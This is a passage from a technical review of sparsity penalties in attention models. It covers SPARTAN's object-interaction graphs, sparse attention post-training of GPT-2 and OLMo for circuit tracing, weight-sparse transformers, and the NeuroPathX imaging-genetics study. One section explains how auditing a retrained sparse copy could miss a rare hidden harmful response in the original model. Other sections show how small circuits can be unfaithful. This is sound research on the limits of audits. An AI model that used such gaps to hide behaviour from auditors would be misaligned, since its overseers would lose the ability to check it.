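Removing an object from a scene shows whether a prediction depends on it, as the word-removal tests described earlier did for words. A heatmap cannot show this. Lei and colleagues removed objects that, according to the true graph or the human labels, had no influence on the object being predicted, and measured how much the prediction error changed. The table gives the average size of the change, in per cent.

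| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 24.5 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| Plain transformer | 1,140.2 | 138.2 | 32.8 |
| Transformer attending only to near neighbours | – | – | 25.5 |
| Global graph | 22.2 | 73.6 | – |

An error cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the plain transformer's figure for Pong must come almost entirely from predictions that got much worse. Some of that may be because the scene is unfamiliar, since the game normally has all four objects. Traffic scenes vary in how many vehicles they contain, and the gap between the models is much smaller there.

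The global graph did as well as SPARTAN in Pong, where the true graph hardly changes, but much worse in CREATE, where the graph changes over time. In traffic, limiting attention to near neighbours helped less than the penalty did. Distance is a poor guide to relevance on a road, since a car far ahead may matter while a nearby one in the opposite lane does not. Other networks given the same traffic test changed by 25 to 38 per cent, and by 22 per cent after training to make them more robust.

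SPARTAN's figures are well above zero, probably partly because some irrelevant objects still had open paths. Softmax may also account for part of the change, because removing an object takes its score out of the total and raises the remaining weights, even if that object's gate was closed.

The test would also give a perfect score of zero to a model that ignores every other object and always predicts straight-line motion. SPARTAN's prediction errors make it unlikely that it does this, but a fuller test would also remove the objects that matter and check that the predictions change as they should.

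### Adapting to changed dynamics

If a model has separated the influences in a scene, a change to one of them should require only a small correction to the model. Lei and colleagues trained SPARTAN on several versions of each simulated environment, for example with gravity on one side of the Pong field or with the cannon disabled. An extra "intervention token" represented each version, and the penalty also counted this token's links to the objects. When the dynamics changed again, they searched for a token that fitted five example trajectories.

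It had the lowest errors on versions from its training data and on new ones, such as Pong with both gravity and a different bounce. On familiar versions, it often predicted as well as if it had been given the version's identity.

This result is weaker evidence about sparsity than the graph errors are, because the researchers adapted the plain transformer by fine-tuning it on the five trajectories instead of searching for a token. The method of adaptation may therefore explain some of the difference. They also note that there may be no token that fits a completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, whereas a fine-tuned model could learn it from enough data.

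### When is the sparsest accurate graph wrong?

When objects always move together, the sparsest accurate graph can be wrong. If a paddle follows a ball and the ball has a shadow, the shadow's position predicts the paddle's movement as well as the ball's position does. The penalty is the same for either edge, so it doesn't help identify the right one. It can even favour the wrong edge. Suppose three balls push a fourth and a gauge shows their combined force. One edge from the gauge can replace the three true edges with no loss of accuracy. Data in which the gauge breaks while the balls keep pushing would reveal the mistake, which is a reason to train on changed environments.

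The graph can also be wrong because of how the network represents objects. If ball A's vector already contains ball B's position, the network can predict A without an edge from B, and the graph will miss a real interaction. In the simulated environments, SPARTAN received the exact outline of every object and encoded each one separately, which reduces this risk. A system that had to find the objects itself would lack this safeguard, and Lei and colleagues list the dependence on well-separated objects as a limitation. They also do not prove that their method finds the true graph when the set of objects changes from scene to scene.

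An overly strict penalty removes real edges, and the right amount of sparsity depends on the system. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity in eight simulated robot tasks, using the simulator's equations instead of a learned model. At each of a million steps per task, they computed for each pair of variables, such as the angle of one joint and the speed of another, whether a small change in one would affect the other at the next step.

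Every variable affected every other at some point in four of the eight tasks, while 5 to 19 per cent of possible influences never appeared in the rest. Local sparsity, where an influence is absent only some of the time, was more common. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, many influences vanish when the string is slack and return when it pulls tight, and in a running robot the influences change with its gait.

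These results support SPARTAN's choice of local graphs over a global one, but Pandaram and colleagues caution that too strong a preference for sparsity can block important interactions. When they trained an ordinary network to predict the next state, adding an L1 penalty on these influences made the network sparser but its predictions less accurate. Their variables mostly describe parts of a single connected body, though, and separate objects such as balls and cars probably interact less.

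### Can sparsity identify masses and springs?

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves when sparsity is enough to identify a system's hidden parameters, such as a ball's mass or a spring's stiffness. Its network compresses an observed trajectory into a few numbers. A SPARTAN decoder then has to reproduce the trajectory from those numbers and the starting state. Ideally, each number would correspond to one physical parameter.

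A network can predict accurately without recovering which objects affect each other. Suppose parameter θ₀ affects only variable x₀, and θ₁ affects only x₁. A network could instead learn a = (θ₀ + θ₁)/2 and b = (θ₀ − θ₁)/2. It would lose no information, since θ₀ = a + b and θ₁ = a − b, but each variable would depend on both a and b. This mixed version needs four edges and the true one needs two, so an edge penalty favours the true one.

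For this to work in general, the true system has to be sparse in the right way. With a global graph, the theorem guarantees that a parameter is identifiable if no other parameter affects everything it affects. This condition is easier to meet with local graphs, because another parameter would have to affect all the same things in *every* local graph to violate it.

One of the paper's test systems shows the difference. A particle moves in two dimensions, with separate damping in each direction and a spring that goes slack near the centre:

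| | Parameters that affect horizontal motion | Parameters that affect vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Spring taut | Horizontal damping, stiffness | Vertical damping, stiffness |
| Spring slack | Horizontal damping | Vertical damping |

A global graph contains only the first row, which identifies the stiffness, the only parameter that affects both directions. This row cannot guarantee that the two dampings are identified, because the stiffness affects everything they affect. The second row separates the dampings from the stiffness but gives no information about the stiffness. Together, the two rows identify all three parameters.

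The experiments mostly agree with the theorem. Each network's score measures how well its best-matching number predicted each true parameter, and a perfect score is 1. In two systems where a global graph is enough, SPARTAN and a network with a fixed sparse graph both scored close to 1. In the particle system above and in a box of five colliding balls, the fixed-graph network failed, while SPARTAN still scored highly. All the networks reproduced the trajectories about equally well, so their accuracy didn't show which ones had found the true parameters.

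A plain transformer also did well with the colliding balls, so the penalty was not essential there. The plain transformer was much less reliable in the two systems where a global graph is enough.

The theorem has limits even with perfect training. If every parameter affects everything all the time, sparsity cannot separate them. If two springs always act in the same way, only their combined stiffness can be identified. The designer also has to know how many parameters there are. If no trajectory leads from one part of the system's range to another, the learned numbers can mean different things in each part. For example, a planet that orbits clockwise never starts to orbit anticlockwise, so the number that encodes the sun's mass could use a different scale for each direction.

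The proof covers only edges from parameters to objects, so it does not guarantee that the edges SPARTAN found between objects in Pong or CREATE are correct. It also assumes that the learned graph has no more edges than the true one, which real training may not achieve. Attention scores tend to become extreme while the network learns to predict, which leaves little gradient for reorganising the network once the edge penalty dominates training. SPARTAN therefore needed another penalty, on extreme scores, to keep the network flexible enough to find the sparser solution.

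## Does sparse attention make a language model's circuits easier to trace?

Nobody has a list of the connections a language model should make between words, like the record of which balls collide in a physics simulator. Researchers instead look for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that each account for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. In an ordinary model, even a simple behaviour can involve dozens of attention heads, and each head may draw on many words. With fewer attention edges, researchers should have fewer heads and routes to check.

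Draye and colleagues tested this on language models that had finished their normal training, in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025, revised and retitled in 2026). They gave each model the hard gates and loss target from SPARTAN and continued training, so that the model closed as many gates as the target allowed.

A small transformer that adds two-digit numbers illustrates the idea. Without a penalty on edges, it gets the sums right, but its attention is spread over the whole input. With the penalty, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the two digits it has to add. In the second layer, it attends to the carried 1 only when there is one. A reader can follow the method from the attention matrices alone.

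### Closing more than 99 per cent of the edges

The main experiments used GPT-2 and OLMo-7B:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

The loss targets are slightly higher than the original losses, although the paper describes the method as "preserving the original pretraining loss". GPT-2's target is 3.50, up from 3.48, which makes it about as uncertain as if it had to pick the next token from 33.1 equally likely ones instead of 32.5. For OLMo, that number rises from 9.5 to 9.9. OLMo's benchmark scores also stayed close to the original's. These declines in performance are small, though GPT-2 might have improved on 3.48 if it had trained for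 those seven days without a penalty.

The percentages are hard to compare because the texts differ in length. In a model that reads from left to right, the average row has 32.5 permitted entries for GPT-2's 64-token texts and 256.5 for OLMo's 512-token texts. If the percentages count only permitted entries, GPT-2's 0.22 per cent leaves 0.07 edges per row in each head, or about ten edges per token across all 144 heads, while OLMo's 0.44 per cent leaves about 1.1 edges per row in each head. OLMo therefore has about sixteen times as many edges per row, although its percentage is only twice as high.

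Most rows in the sparse GPT-2 are therefore empty. Some of the lost edges probably had little effect. Heads in ordinary language models often put much of their attention on the first token of a text, a pattern called an attention sink. A softmax head must assign all its attention weight even when it has no useful output, whereas a gated head can leave the row empty. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token is mostly confined to the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer onwards.

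The ordinary models relied on their many small attention weights, and the extra training removed that reliance. In the first version of the study, which used GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, Draye and colleagues kept only the largest attention weights of the ordinary models and set the rest to zero. Predictions became much worse, even though keeping one weight per row leaves more edges than the sparse models had.

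This makes it misleading to call the missing edges redundant. Barez and colleagues, whose survey Draye co-authored, suggest that many attention patterns "may be redundant noise". The experiment shows that a model can predict almost as well with far fewer edges, but not that those edges did nothing in the model that had them.

### How many heads does a task need?

To test whether the sparse models' circuits are smaller, Draye and colleagues used tasks with clearly correct answers. In one, the prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and the correct continuation is "John". In another, the prompt is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and any ending from 64 to 99 is correct. A third task is to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They also tested OLMo on completing a function's documentation with the correct argument, and gave it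 longer sentences in the name task.

For each prompt, the researchers made a corrupted version, such as one with the year 1301 in place of 1363. They used activation patching to score how much each head contributed to the right answer. Then they froze all but the highest-scoring heads and measured how much higher the model still scored the right answer than the wrong ones. If the full model scored "John" 4.0 points above "Mary", for example, a circuit that explains 90 per cent of the behaviour would need a gap of at least 3.6 points.

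On the copying task, the ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads to reach 90 per cent, and the sparse one needed nine. This reduction was larger than in the main tests, where the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The number of edges fell by a factor of 5.4 to 97.

In the first version of the study, a circuit's edges link one head to another, while attention edges link two tokens within a single head. The revised version calls the circuit edges "attention edges". There are too many circuit edges to patch one by one, so the first version used attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient. For example, if corrupting the prompt changes an activation by 2 and the output changes by 0.3 for each unit of that activation, the estimated effect is 0.6. This method is quick, but it can be wrong when the output does not change in proportion to the activation.

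These figures come from ranking components separately for each prompt, and different prompts may produce different short lists. Explaining how a model handles names in general requires one list that works for all of them. When Draye and colleagues pooled the scores for each task, sparse models still tended to have smaller circuits, but the first version of their paper suggests that the advantage shrinks. In that version, sparse models needed 50 to 100 times fewer edges per prompt and 20 to 50 times fewer for the pooled ranking. A few heads recovered about three quarters of the behaviour across prompts, and the rest was recovered slowly as more heads were added.

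### Explaining why a head attends where it does

An *attribution graph* gives more detail than a list of nine heads, which doesn't show what information the heads pass on. The graph's nodes are features, patterns in the model's activations that respond to recognisable content. Its links estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Draye and colleagues obtained the features by training cross-layer transcoders. These are wide networks that learn to imitate the model's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) with only a few features active at a time.

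The calculation holds attention fixed, which keeps the sums simple but doesn't explain why the heads attended to those tokens. To explain this, a researcher has to work out which features made the query match the key, for every head and every pair of positions that carried a contribution. An ordinary model usually has too many pairs for this to be practical. In the sparse GPT-2, the same kind of contribution passed through 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads.

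Their example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should complete with "small". Pruning reduces the sparse GPT-2's graph from 459 features to 82. Most of these belong to four groups, which the researchers label opposition, size, brackets and the final answer. Information has to travel from "large" to the last quotation mark, where the model predicts the next word. Only a few heads carry it, and at that position they attend almost exclusively to "large". Features for size and opposition explain most of this attention. Draye and colleagues conclude that these heads carry the content of "large" forward and turn it into something close to "small".

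The explanation is plausible and much more specific than a heatmap, but some features don't closely match their labels. The two printed "bracket" features respond to words inside quotation marks, and one feature in the "opposition" group responds to "wider" in phrases such as "the wider region". The graph's replacement score is 0.82, so nearly a fifth of the influence on the answer passes through parts of the computation that the features do not capture. A direct test would be to block the edge from "large" in those heads and see whether the model still predicts "small".

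The transcoders may also misrepresent how the model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested them on a toy model with a known computation. The transcoders could replace a chain of steps with a sum of separate single steps that gave the same output. In the example above, a process that first identifies the relation and then applies it might appear as several direct links to "small". Sparse attention would not prevent this error, because it arises when the transcoders imitate the feed-forward layers.

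### Which model does the circuit describe?

The extra training changes the model, so a circuit in the sparse GPT-2 may not exist in the original. Draye and colleagues compared the two models and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same on the tasks with names and years. They give no chance level, but two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would share about three, while an overlap of 40 to 50 per cent means eight to ten. The extra training therefore kept part of the original division of labour among the heads.

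The edges overlap much less. For each sparse head, the researchers compared the open edges with the same number of largest weights in the corresponding head of the original model. Between 5 and 10 per cent matched, against 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads.

The low overlap may partly reflect how the original model's edges were chosen. The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax always gives that edge a weight of one. Many other large weights go to the first token because it serves as an attention sink. These edges fill the original model's list but carry little useful content. The overlap might be higher if each weight were multiplied by the length of its value vector, though there is no way to know how much higher.

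Draye and colleagues say their extra training is meant to reorganise the original circuit, not preserve it, because they think ordinary models often distribute a task too widely. That is a reasonable goal for building models that people can understand, but it is less useful for auditing a model already in use, because a clear explanation of the sparse copy may be wrong about the original.

The loss target does not remove this risk. Suppose a model has a hidden harmful response that appears at one token in 100,000. If the extra training erased the response and raised the loss at those tokens by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001, well within the 0.04 rise that OLMo's target allowed. An auditor could then examine the sparse copy, find no sign of the response and wrongly clear the original. The copy could also acquire a fault that the original never had.

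Developers could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse model itself, so that auditors examine the network the public uses. They would then have to repeat their other safety and performance tests. Alternatively, an auditor could treat the sparse circuit as a hypothesis and test it by patching the same heads in the original model. Given the overlap, roughly half of the important heads might fail that check, but the rest would be a better starting point than all 144.

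Barez and colleagues say the main limitation of attention-sparse training is that it requires fine-tuning. For an audit, this is a problem less because of the expense than because fine-tuning produces a different model.

### How much of the reduction was to be expected?

A circuit with fewer heads has fewer possible edges between them. Sixty-one heads form 1,830 pairs and nine heads form 36, so a sevenfold reduction in heads can reduce the edges about fiftyfold. (The true counts are somewhat lower because heads in the same layer cannot feed one another.) In the main tests, the largest reduction in heads was 4.5-fold, which could account for a reduction in edges of about 20-fold. If the 97-fold reduction in edges came from the same task, the smaller number of heads would leave a factor of about five unexplained.

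The comparison looks no better if the circuit's edges are entries in attention matrices. The extra training cut GPT-2's attention edges 455-fold, to 0.22 per cent of the original number, and OLMo's 227-fold. A task circuit that shrinks 97-fold has therefore shrunk less than the model's attention as a whole. Either way, the lower edge count is not a success independent of the sparsity of the matrices.

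The reduction in heads is better evidence. The penalty rewards closed gates on ordinary text rather than small circuits for particular tasks, so the sparse model could have spread its remaining edges over just as many heads. But the head counts don't cover the feed-forward layers. The extra training could change those too, and they may do more of the computation now that less information arrives through attention. A fuller comparison would count the features each model needs for the same prompt. If the sparse model needed fewer heads but many more features, its circuits would not be simpler overall.

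The tasks are also simple. Each has a one-token answer, and a person can easily say which earlier words determine it. Draye and colleagues point out that simple tasks are normal in circuit research and that some of theirs are harder than usual. But such tasks suit sparse attention particularly well. Judging whether a long review is mostly favourable, by contrast, depends on many words at once. The researchers acknowledge that tasks requiring dense or long-range attention need more study.

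Short texts limit the results further. GPT-2 saw only 64 tokens at a time during the extra training, about as many as there are in this paragraph's first three sentences. Draye and colleagues ran one preliminary test on texts of 8,192 tokens, using a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters. They trained an ordinary and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens, which makes this a fairer comparison than the main one. The models then had to find a fact or a passkey hidden in a long text:

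| | Ordinary | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Hidden passkey | 0.925 | 0.922 |

The sparse model kept about 0.4 per cent of its edges, so the percentage hardly changed. But at this length, 0.4 per cent of the permitted entries is about 134,000 edges per attention matrix, compared with about five in GPT-2's 64-token texts. Nobody could read such a matrix edge by edge. Finding one hidden fact is a good test of long-range attention, but it needs few edges by design. The researchers did not trace any circuits in this model, and they call the result preliminary.

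Efficiency research has tested sparse attention more extensively on long texts. In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot, Li and colleagues tested six methods that need no extra training. They used nine tasks, texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and as little as a twentieth of the usual attention. Testing much sparser attention on a similar range of tasks would show where it begins to fail, but not whether anyone can understand the attention that remains.

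### Making the weights sparse instead

No independent team appears to have published a replication or direct criticism of the sparse post-training results. Researchers have examined a related method more closely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from scratch with most of their *weights* fixed at zero. Weights are the learned numbers that connect one part of the network to another, and unlike attention weights, they stay the same for every input. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand was nonzero.

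The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. At the same overall loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. One circuit determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer detect an opening mark and its type. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and each node is a single neuron or channel, far smaller than an attention head.

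Gao and colleagues also checked that their circuits were necessary. When they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model still performed well on the task, but removing the circuit from the full model severely damaged performance. Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text, so they predicted that additional text should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make more mistakes on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that a sparse model can sometimes reveal a weakness in a dense one even without sharing its circuits.

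This approach takes much more compute than sparse post-training. Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Draye and colleagues started from a finished 7-billion-parameter model and needed one chip for two weeks. Gao and colleagues have also begun to work on explaining existing models. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model at each layer. The combined network has to keep predicting well when part of the computation switches from one model to the other. Sparse post-training has no such requirement and accepts any circuit that keeps the loss low enough. The results with bridges are still preliminary.

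### Small circuits that mislead

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main comparison on short English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and many looked easy to interpret. But the method, which searches for a small set of nodes that performs the task, could produce circuits that the full model did not use.

In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsensical task: predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, but a faithful method should not find a small circuit for a skill the model has no reason to have learned.

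In another case, the model had to choose a pronoun, and one attention head in the full model attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond to names, so the other words contributed almost nothing. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the head did not need to attend to the name, even though doing so was an important part of what the full model did.

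The circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new sentences. Drori searched for them using sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed by using the wrong name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on this method. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong. Repeating the search with a different random seed could produce a circuit with the opposite behaviour.

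The size of a circuit depends partly on how the parts outside it are switched off. Setting them to zero usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, so Drori chose zero, but later wondered whether averages would have been more faithful. Normalisation adds to this concern because it amplifies the weak signals that remain when most of the network is switched off. A small circuit can then look sufficient even though it contributes little in the full model. When Drori fixed the amount of amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger.

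Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, so these results do not refute either kind of sparse model. They do affect how to interpret the head counts of Draye and colleagues, who report whichever way of freezing heads gives each model the smaller circuit. The smaller circuit is not necessarily the more faithful one, although freezing a sparse head at zero is a natural choice, since a head with all its gates closed outputs zero anyway. Draye and colleagues' method ranks heads by patching scores instead of searching through combinations, which reduces the risk of finding spurious circuits. Running the method on the nonsense task would be an easy way to measure by how much.

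A component that seems to have one function on a narrow task can have another elsewhere, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights across the full range of training text. Nobody appears to have done the same for the edges of a model with sparse attention.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out that tests of faithfulness are proxies because the true circuit of a language model is never known. They built a small model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer can be active for a given token. When they trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. A part of the sparse model may therefore have no single counterpart in the dense one, even when one model learns directly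 from the other.

### Taking attention apart without retraining the model

Ideally, an auditor would find a simpler description of what a model already does, without changing the model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate module called Lorsa to reproduce the output of each attention layer. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in a layer with about 6,000 narrow ones, of which only 64 are active for any token. Each narrow head can write in only one direction, so it can pass on only one kind of information.

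This addresses a problem that sparse attention matrices leave unsolved. Closing edges shows which token a head draws on, but it does not separate the messages carried by the edges that stay open. A single open edge in GPT-2 carries a value vector with 64 entries, which may combine several unrelated messages. One message may also be split among several heads. He et al. found that about a quarter of their narrow heads corresponded to behaviour spread over more than one original head.

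Llama-3.1-8B has narrow heads that handle arithmetic. For the sum "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three.

Lorsa leaves the original model unchanged but may not explain it faithfully. It is trained to match an attention layer's output, not to compute it in the same way, and its queries and keys are not just copies of the original ones. Its attention patterns can therefore differ from the model's, which makes the explanation approximate. Sparse post-training gives an exact explanation, but of a model that the training has changed.

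*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) stays closer to the original computation. It splits the interaction between a head's queries and keys into pairs of directions, each of which contributes to the attention score. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a few of these pairs account for most of the difference between a head's attention to one token and its attention to others, and this pattern develops during ordinary training. A few pairs can therefore explain why one attention weight is large, even when many other weights in the same row are non-zero.

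Ordinary feed-forward layers may also be simpler than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that circuits in unmodified language models are as sparse when described with individual neurons as when described with features from specially trained networks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts circuits by breaking down the weights of a finished model, partly to avoid having to train a sparse one. A useful next experiment would be to apply one of these methods to the ordinary GPT-2 and compare its circuits with those of the sparse GPT-2 on the same prompts. If the circuits were similar in size, retraining would offer little advantage to someone who wants to understand the original model.

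## Does enforced agreement across patients reveal a shared pattern or create one?

When a trained model attends to the same biological pathways in every patient, the patients may share a disease mechanism. But if the training penalised differences in attention between patients, the model might have shown the same agreement without any shared mechanism. NeuroPathX, an imaging-genetics network, is a good test case because Wang and colleagues trained it with both a consistency penalty and a sparsity penalty, and also without each one.

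### How much did the penalties help?

NeuroPathX predicts a diagnosis from a person's genes and an MRI scan. For each of 177 pathways, it adds up the person's genetic variants, weighted by how strongly earlier studies linked them to the disorder. For each brain region, it uses volume, surface area, and the average and variability of cortical thickness. The autism data cover 98 autistic people and 67 controls, with 210 regions. The Alzheimer's data cover 168 patients and 270 controls, with 68 regions. Wang and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the people into ten groups and tests a model on each group after training it on the other nine.

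The table compares the full model with the two reduced versions and with two earlier networks, SurvPATH and G-MIND, that have no consistency penalty. The last row shows a rule that gives every patient the more common label.

| Model | Autism: accuracy | Autism: AUC | Alzheimer's: accuracy | Alzheimer's: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.880 |
| No similarity penalty | 0.586 | 0.652 | 0.746 | 0.856 |
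| No sparsity penalty | 0.620 | 0.662 | 0.758 | 0.858 |
| SurvPATH | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.908 |
| G-MIND | 0.569 | 0.618 | 0.800 | 0.897 |
| Same label for everyone | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.500 |

On the autism data, the full model classifies about eight more people correctly than a rule that calls everyone autistic. Without the similarity penalty, it is slightly less accurate than that rule. Without the sparsity penalty, it classifies only about four fewer people correctly than the full model, which is not a statistically significant difference.

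The autism results without the sparsity penalty also contain an error. The paper gives 0.743 for both sensitivity (the share of patients identified) and specificity (the share of controls identified). Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it should also be about 0.743, but the paper reports 0.620. The reported spread across folds is also 0.27 for both, which suggests that someone copied one cell into the other. If the specificity is right, the sensitivity should be about 0.54.

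The gains are larger for Alzheimer's disease, where the similarity penalty raised accuracy by 8 points. It raised specificity from 0.724 to 0.884 but lowered sensitivity from 0.781 to 0.733, so the model correctly identified about 43 more controls but missed about eight more patients. AUC, which doesn't depend on where the model draws the line between patients and controls, rose by only 0.024. Part of the accuracy gain therefore probably came from moving that line so that the model classified more people as controls, the larger group. SurvPATH has a significantly higher AUC than NeuroPathX, so enforced agreement wasn't needed to rank people well.

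Removing the sparsity penalty lowered accuracy by 7 points, a surprisingly large effect given how little the penalty adds to the loss. An Alzheimer's matrix has 12,036 entries, and if every one were 0.5, the weighted penalty would add only 0.008 to a subject's loss. Some of the drop in accuracy may be chance variation between training runs. Training each version with several random seeds would show how much.

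In their published reply to the conference's reviewers, Wang and colleagues explain that they chose the network's dimensions by a search on the autism data, then used the same dimensions and penalty weights for Alzheimer's disease without retuning them. The autism scores may therefore be somewhat inflated, but this is less of a concern for the Alzheimer's scores.

### Better predictions do not show that patients agree

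Wang and colleagues conclude from the reduced versions that both penalties are critical for "capturing robust interactions", but they tested prediction. Almost any penalty that stops a network from memorising a small dataset can improve its predictions, even if the assumption behind the penalty is wrong.

PIME, the brain-network model of Zhang and colleagues, is a useful comparison because its consistency penalty only discourages differences between the results for a person's scan and for a damaged copy of it, not differences between patients. The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without this penalty, and without a separate penalty that makes the model's weights on brain regions sparse.

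| Version | Autism | Alzheimer's (three classes) | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 72.5 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| No consistency penalty | 67.5 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| No sparsity penalty | 68.9 | 62.9 | 68.8 |

The consistency penalty adds about 5 points on every dataset. NeuroPathX gained a similar 6 points on autism by making patients resemble controls, although the two penalties rest on quite different assumptions about disease.

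Wang and colleagues could test whether the accuracy gain depends on a shared set of pathways by shuffling the order of the pathways for one person in each pair before comparing the row sums. The penalty would then match unrelated pathways. If accuracy still rose as much, the gain would come from constraining the network rather than from shared pathways.

Results for complete models are even less informative about agreement. *GSAformer*, which applies group sparsity to attention across subjects, improved classification by 3.8, 4.1 and 14.7 per cent over a standard transformer on three datasets. Xu and colleagues report that a network with three losses for group consistency outperformed earlier methods on four datasets. Both models differ from their competitors in several ways at once, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of making subjects agree.

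### The same seven pathways in both groups

To identify important pathways, Wang and colleagues averaged the attention matrices from the test folds separately for patients and controls, then ranked the pathways by their row sums. They reported those in the top seven for both groups. For autism, these were regulation of the actin cytoskeleton, vascular smooth muscle contraction, Hedgehog signalling, MAPK signalling, focal adhesion, cytokine–receptor interaction and olfactory transduction.

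That makes seven pathways, so the two groups must have had the same top seven. The Alzheimer's list also has seven. This overlap is far above chance, since two random selections of seven from 177 pathways would share 0.28 on average. But the similarity penalty may have produced it by pushing the network to give patients and controls the same row sums, which determine the ranking. The groups might also have agreed closely without it, since the same learned weights compute everyone's attention. Wang and colleagues had already trained a version without the penalty, but they report only its prediction scores, not its pathways.

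This way of choosing pathways also fits poorly with the clinical aim Wang and colleagues state in their reply to reviewers, which is to find links between regions and pathways that "consistently distinguish patients from controls". A pathway that ranks equally high in both groups can help with this only if it attends to different regions in each. The regions differed noticeably between patients and controls in the Alzheimer's data but tended to overlap in the autism data. They take the overlap as a sign of more varied brain changes in autism. A simpler explanation is that the model, with an accuracy of 0.644, had not found much difference between the groups.

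A pathway's size may also affect its rank. Its score is a sum over its genes, so larger pathways can have larger and more variable scores. Olfactory transduction, for example, contains several hundred genes, mostly for smell receptors. Ranking the pathways by size alone would be a simple baseline.

### Two lists that both fit the literature

The evidence that the pathways are biologically meaningful is that they agree with earlier research. Wang and colleagues describe the autism pathways as related to perception, brain inflammation and communication between cells, all of which earlier studies had linked to autism. One reviewer objected that the biological validation was limited.

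A later study by the same group shows how weak this kind of support can be. In *CALM*, Wang, Jacokes and colleagues (2026) looked for links between pathways and brain regions in autism using much larger datasets, with brain scans from 1,898 people and genetic data from 2,452 others. Their four strongest pathways were the intestinal immune network for IgA production, Wnt signalling, sulfur metabolism and NOD-like receptor signalling. None is among NeuroPathX's seven for autism, although the IgA network is on its list for Alzheimer's disease. The researchers again found their results consistent with the autism literature.

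The lack of overlap doesn't show that either list is wrong, because four random pathways would miss a given list of seven about 85 per cent of the time, and the two methods rank pathways differently. But if two lists with nothing in common both fit the literature, fitting the literature is an easy test to pass. A harder test would be to ask experts to pick out the model's list from among several random lists of pathways of similar size.

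CALM goes further than a consistency penalty by learning a single table of associations for everyone, so individuals cannot differ in it. The researchers checked the table's stability by training on five overlapping portions of the data and dividing each association's average by its standard deviation across the five runs. The absolute value of this ratio exceeded 1 for 72 per cent of associations and 2 for 47 per cent. If the values were independent random numbers, it would exceed 1 for only about 10 per cent and 2 for about 1 per cent, so the table is clearly not just noise. But the runs shared most of their training data, so the check provides little evidence about whether the associations would recur in new people.

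A variant of the method matches each person's brain and genetic data instead of matching groups. Its table correlated at 0.87 with the original. This supports the use of unpaired data, though the two versions could also agree because of their shared design.

CALM's diagnoses were less encouraging, with an accuracy of 0.572 on a separate cohort of 198 people. That is about eight more correct answers than labelling everyone autistic would give. This was a stricter test than cross-validation because the people came from a different study, but it tested the diagnoses and not the associations.

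### Do the genes affect the diagnosis?

Because NeuroPathX's attention values come only from the MRI scan, genes can influence the diagnosis only by changing the attention weights. If everyone had the same attention matrix, a person's genes would have no effect on the diagnosis.

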